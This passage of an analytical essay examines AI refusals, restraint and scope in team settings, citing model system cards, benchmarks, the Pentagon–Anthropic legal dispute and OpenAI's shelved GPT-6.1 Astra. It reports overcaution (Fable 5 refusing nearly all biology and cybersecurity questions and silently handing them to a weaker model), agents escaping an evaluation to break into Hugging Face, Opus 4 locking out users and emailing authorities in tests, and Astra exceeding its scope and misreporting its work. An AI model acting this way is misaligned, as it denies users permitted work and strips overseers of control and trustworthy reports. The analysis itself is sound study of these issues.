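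Sonnet 5 moved the other way. In security-related coding tests, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Both results look like a change in the threshold for refusing. A model that declines anything that seems more than slightly suspicious stops more attackers and more defenders, because both may ask how to find a flaw in a piece of software.

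A model can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones only if it gets better at telling them apart, and some models have. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the earlier Opus 4.6's refusals of harmless requests with rich context had fallen to 0.04%.

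OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a model that refused everything would score 100%, so without a matching figure for legitimate requests, the result doesn't show how well Astra tells them from harmful ones. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk, so two colleagues could ask the same question and get different answers.

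A refusal rate that is tiny in conversation can become noticeable in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the agent has the same independent chance of wrongly refusing at each. A 0.04% chance per step would interrupt about 2% of tasks, and a 0.86% chance would interrupt about 35%.

Evaluators found a similar figure for Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, but for a different reason. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5 flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to an older model, Opus 4.8, in the middle of a task. Vals AI, which also tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions in those two fields. A marketing team might never notice such a limit, but a virology laboratory would encounter it constantly. An average over-refusal rate is therefore a poor guide for either of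 them, and the level of harm at which refusal is worthwhile also differs between them.

The handover to Opus 4.8 is a form of constructive refusal, since the team still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. Vals AI published one set of scores that included these answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both are reasonable ways to score a colleague who passes work on. But on Agents' Last Exam, the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the response, so a user might have relied on the weaker model's work without knowing it.

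Many of these blocks come from classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, so they reveal little about the model's own disposition. Anthropic says it knows that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some benign uses, though they make fewer mistakes than those on Fable 5 did at launch. In November 2026 the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. NDTV Profit reports in *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) that these are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general release and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Any difference in their performance on the same work would show fairly directly how much the safeguards reduce the model's usefulness.

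### What tests of a single agent leave out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out lasting relationships with users, long-term memory, other agents and feedback from an organisation. These are most of what makes a team. When an honest agent reports that only 30 patients qualify, its manager might lower the quota or give the job to another agent, but the benchmark ends before either can happen.

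The effect of one scrupulous agent on a team probably depends on whether agents can act alone or need each other's approval. Suppose four agents share the trial job, and each would independently falsify the records a quarter of the time. If any of them can change the records alone, at least one will falsify them 68% of the time, and replacing one agent with one that never cheats reduces this only to 58%. If all four have to approve a change, falsification happens just 0.4% of the time, and one agent that never cheats reduces it to zero. Real agents wouldn't act independently, particularly if they ran on the same model and could persuade one another.

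No published experiment seems to put one scrupulous agent among less scrupulous ones and measure both the group's behaviour and its performance. An accident in July 2026 gives a hint. A large group of OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The other 500 or so did not prevent the attack. They may have had scruples about it or been busy with something else.

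### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that being unhelpful has real downsides and is never a safe default, though it is sometimes justified. The company wants Claude to be able to act as a conscientious objector by raising concerns, proposing alternatives or declining to take part. It also wants Claude to object openly rather than hand over deliberately poor work while pretending to do its best.

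This is largely consistent with the research on wording, except that Anthropic does not require Claude to give its reasons for declining. That is reasonable, since an explanation can help someone get around a safeguard. But an AI teammate that doesn't give its reasons may lose some of its colleagues' trust, as the robot did in Webb and colleagues' firefighting game.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. OpenAI also wants an agent to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers what it may do to reach its goal, what side effects are acceptable and when it should stop and ask. Like Anthropic, OpenAI counts needless refusal as a failure.

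Both documents contain firm rules and leave room for judgement, so they differ in emphasis. A team might find a model that follows written rules easier to predict, but it might be better off with one that uses its judgement in a case that no rule covers, such as a vehicle that stops beside an occupied house.

### Declining and taking the initiative

An AI that refuses to help with wrongdoing leaves people to decide what to do next, whereas one that reports its user to the police, a regulator or a newspaper makes that decision itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes test scenarios in which the model had access to software tools, found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and had been told to take initiative. In these scenarios, the model sometimes locked the users out of their systems or emailed the authorities and the press.

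The case for allowing such action is that refusal often protects nobody. If the AI declines to falsify the trial data, the company can find someone else to do it, and the patients are no safer. Society expects some professionals to report serious harm even when their employer objects, and an AI may see evidence that no human employee has seen. The possibility of a report might also deter wrongdoing.

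The main argument against having an AI report wrongdoing is that false accusations would be common even if it were rarely wrong about any one person. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves serious wrongdoing, and that the AI reports 90% of these and mistakenly reports 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would make 90 correct accusations and about 1,000 false ones. The AI often sees only a few files, and what looks like fraud may be a test, a training exercise or a forgery planted to frame a rival. Someone can lose their job over a mistaken accusation, which is worse than the time wasted by a mistaken refusal.

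Reporting to outsiders could also harm the team when nothing is wrong. People who think an AI might report them have a reason to withhold information from it, which makes it worse at its ordinary work. No experiment in this field appears to have measured this effect, but it is plausible, since employees also withhold information from the boss Mayer and colleagues describe, who punishes bad news.

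OpenAI and Anthropic both currently oppose whistleblowing by their models. OpenAI doesn't want its models to enforce law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once other options have run out. But it thinks Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society isn't ready to handle such reports, so for now it wants Claude to more or less rule them out.

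This seems the better policy while nobody knows the rate of false accusations. As a compromise, an organisation could still authorise its AI to raise concerns with a named person, such as a compliance officer. The accused would then face an internal inquiry before any public accusation. Colleagues would also know in advance where a concern might go, though the arrangement fails if the compliance officer is part of the fraud.

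### The Pentagon and Claude

The US defence department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to an Anthropic court petition described in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). That September, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

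The department held that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating how. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) recounts that after the talks broke down, President Trump issued an order in February 2026 for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

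Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the rulings conflict. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the designation under one law was "illegal and baseless", and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat reports in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law applies to the company's conduct regardless of its motives.

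Anthropic wrote the two bans into its contract terms, and the majority noted that it also "encodes restrictions into Claude" so that the model won't perform certain tasks. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change the model further and stop it from doing work the contract allowed. An officer who works with Claude therefore has to consider what the company might decide later as well as how the model behaves now.

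Claude's own refusals also played some part. According to PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work. Such refusals probably harm a military team more day to day than the two bans do, since analysts can plan around a known ban but not around a model that unexpectedly won't summarise an intercepted message because it describes an attack.

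Anthropic defended one of the two bans partly by arguing that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human involved. If this is right, an army that accepted the ban would lose little for now, and the disagreement would be less about ethics than about how well the models work. The weapons system with the two officers would probably fall under this ban if it chose when to strike.

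The dispute is good evidence of how one powerful buyer weighs limits against usefulness, but not of how much the limits harm its teams. The appeals court had to decide whether the department's fears were reasonable under the law, and neither ruling compared units that used Claude with units that used something else. Judge Lin's ruling still left the department free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so a maker may lose a lot of money over limits that its other customers hardly notice.

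Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Until the court decides, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the federal government can still buy it.

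### A more persistent model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests flagged safety concerns. Astra had still improved in ways an employer would notice. It was better at doing demanding tasks from start to finish without human help, and less prone to "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) describes as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard.

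The same model was worse at staying within its authorised scope. It carried on with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In a fuller version of the interview (Reporter.gr, *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, 2026), Jain said the difficulty was keeping a model within its limits without making it lazy when it meets an obstacle.

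An example with invented numbers shows why a firm might prefer the less persistent model. Suppose the old model completes 85 tasks in 100 and reports on them honestly. The new one completes 95 but misreports five, and nobody can tell which five. If checking a task takes ten minutes, the team has to spend about 16 hours checking all 95 to gain ten more finished tasks. In Steiner's terms, the new model raises both the team's potential and its process losses, but a score that counted only finished tasks would leave out the losses.

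This case is only partly about moral character. Reporting one's own work honestly is a matter of integrity, but staying within scope means deferring to the user, which an agent declines to do when it refuses on moral grounds. An agent that always stayed within its authorised scope would still fire beside the house if the commander had authorised it. The two kinds of restraint can even conflict, because an agent that contacts a regulator on its own initiative for moral reasons is acting outside its scope.

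Outsiders must take these results largely on trust because they come from OpenAI's own tests and from interviews. OpenAI said earlier that the released GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding tool. But *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (Mint, 2026) reports an independent finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings can be true if the model behaves well on ordinary coding and worse in cybersecurity tasks where an attack would help. A team that uses it for both would need to know which kind each task is.

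Anthropic released Opus 5.5 six days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work and is much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries. If that holds up outside Anthropic's own tests, developers can make an agent both more capable and more restrained, and the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra may come more from how OpenAI trained it than from any general conflict between capability and restraint.
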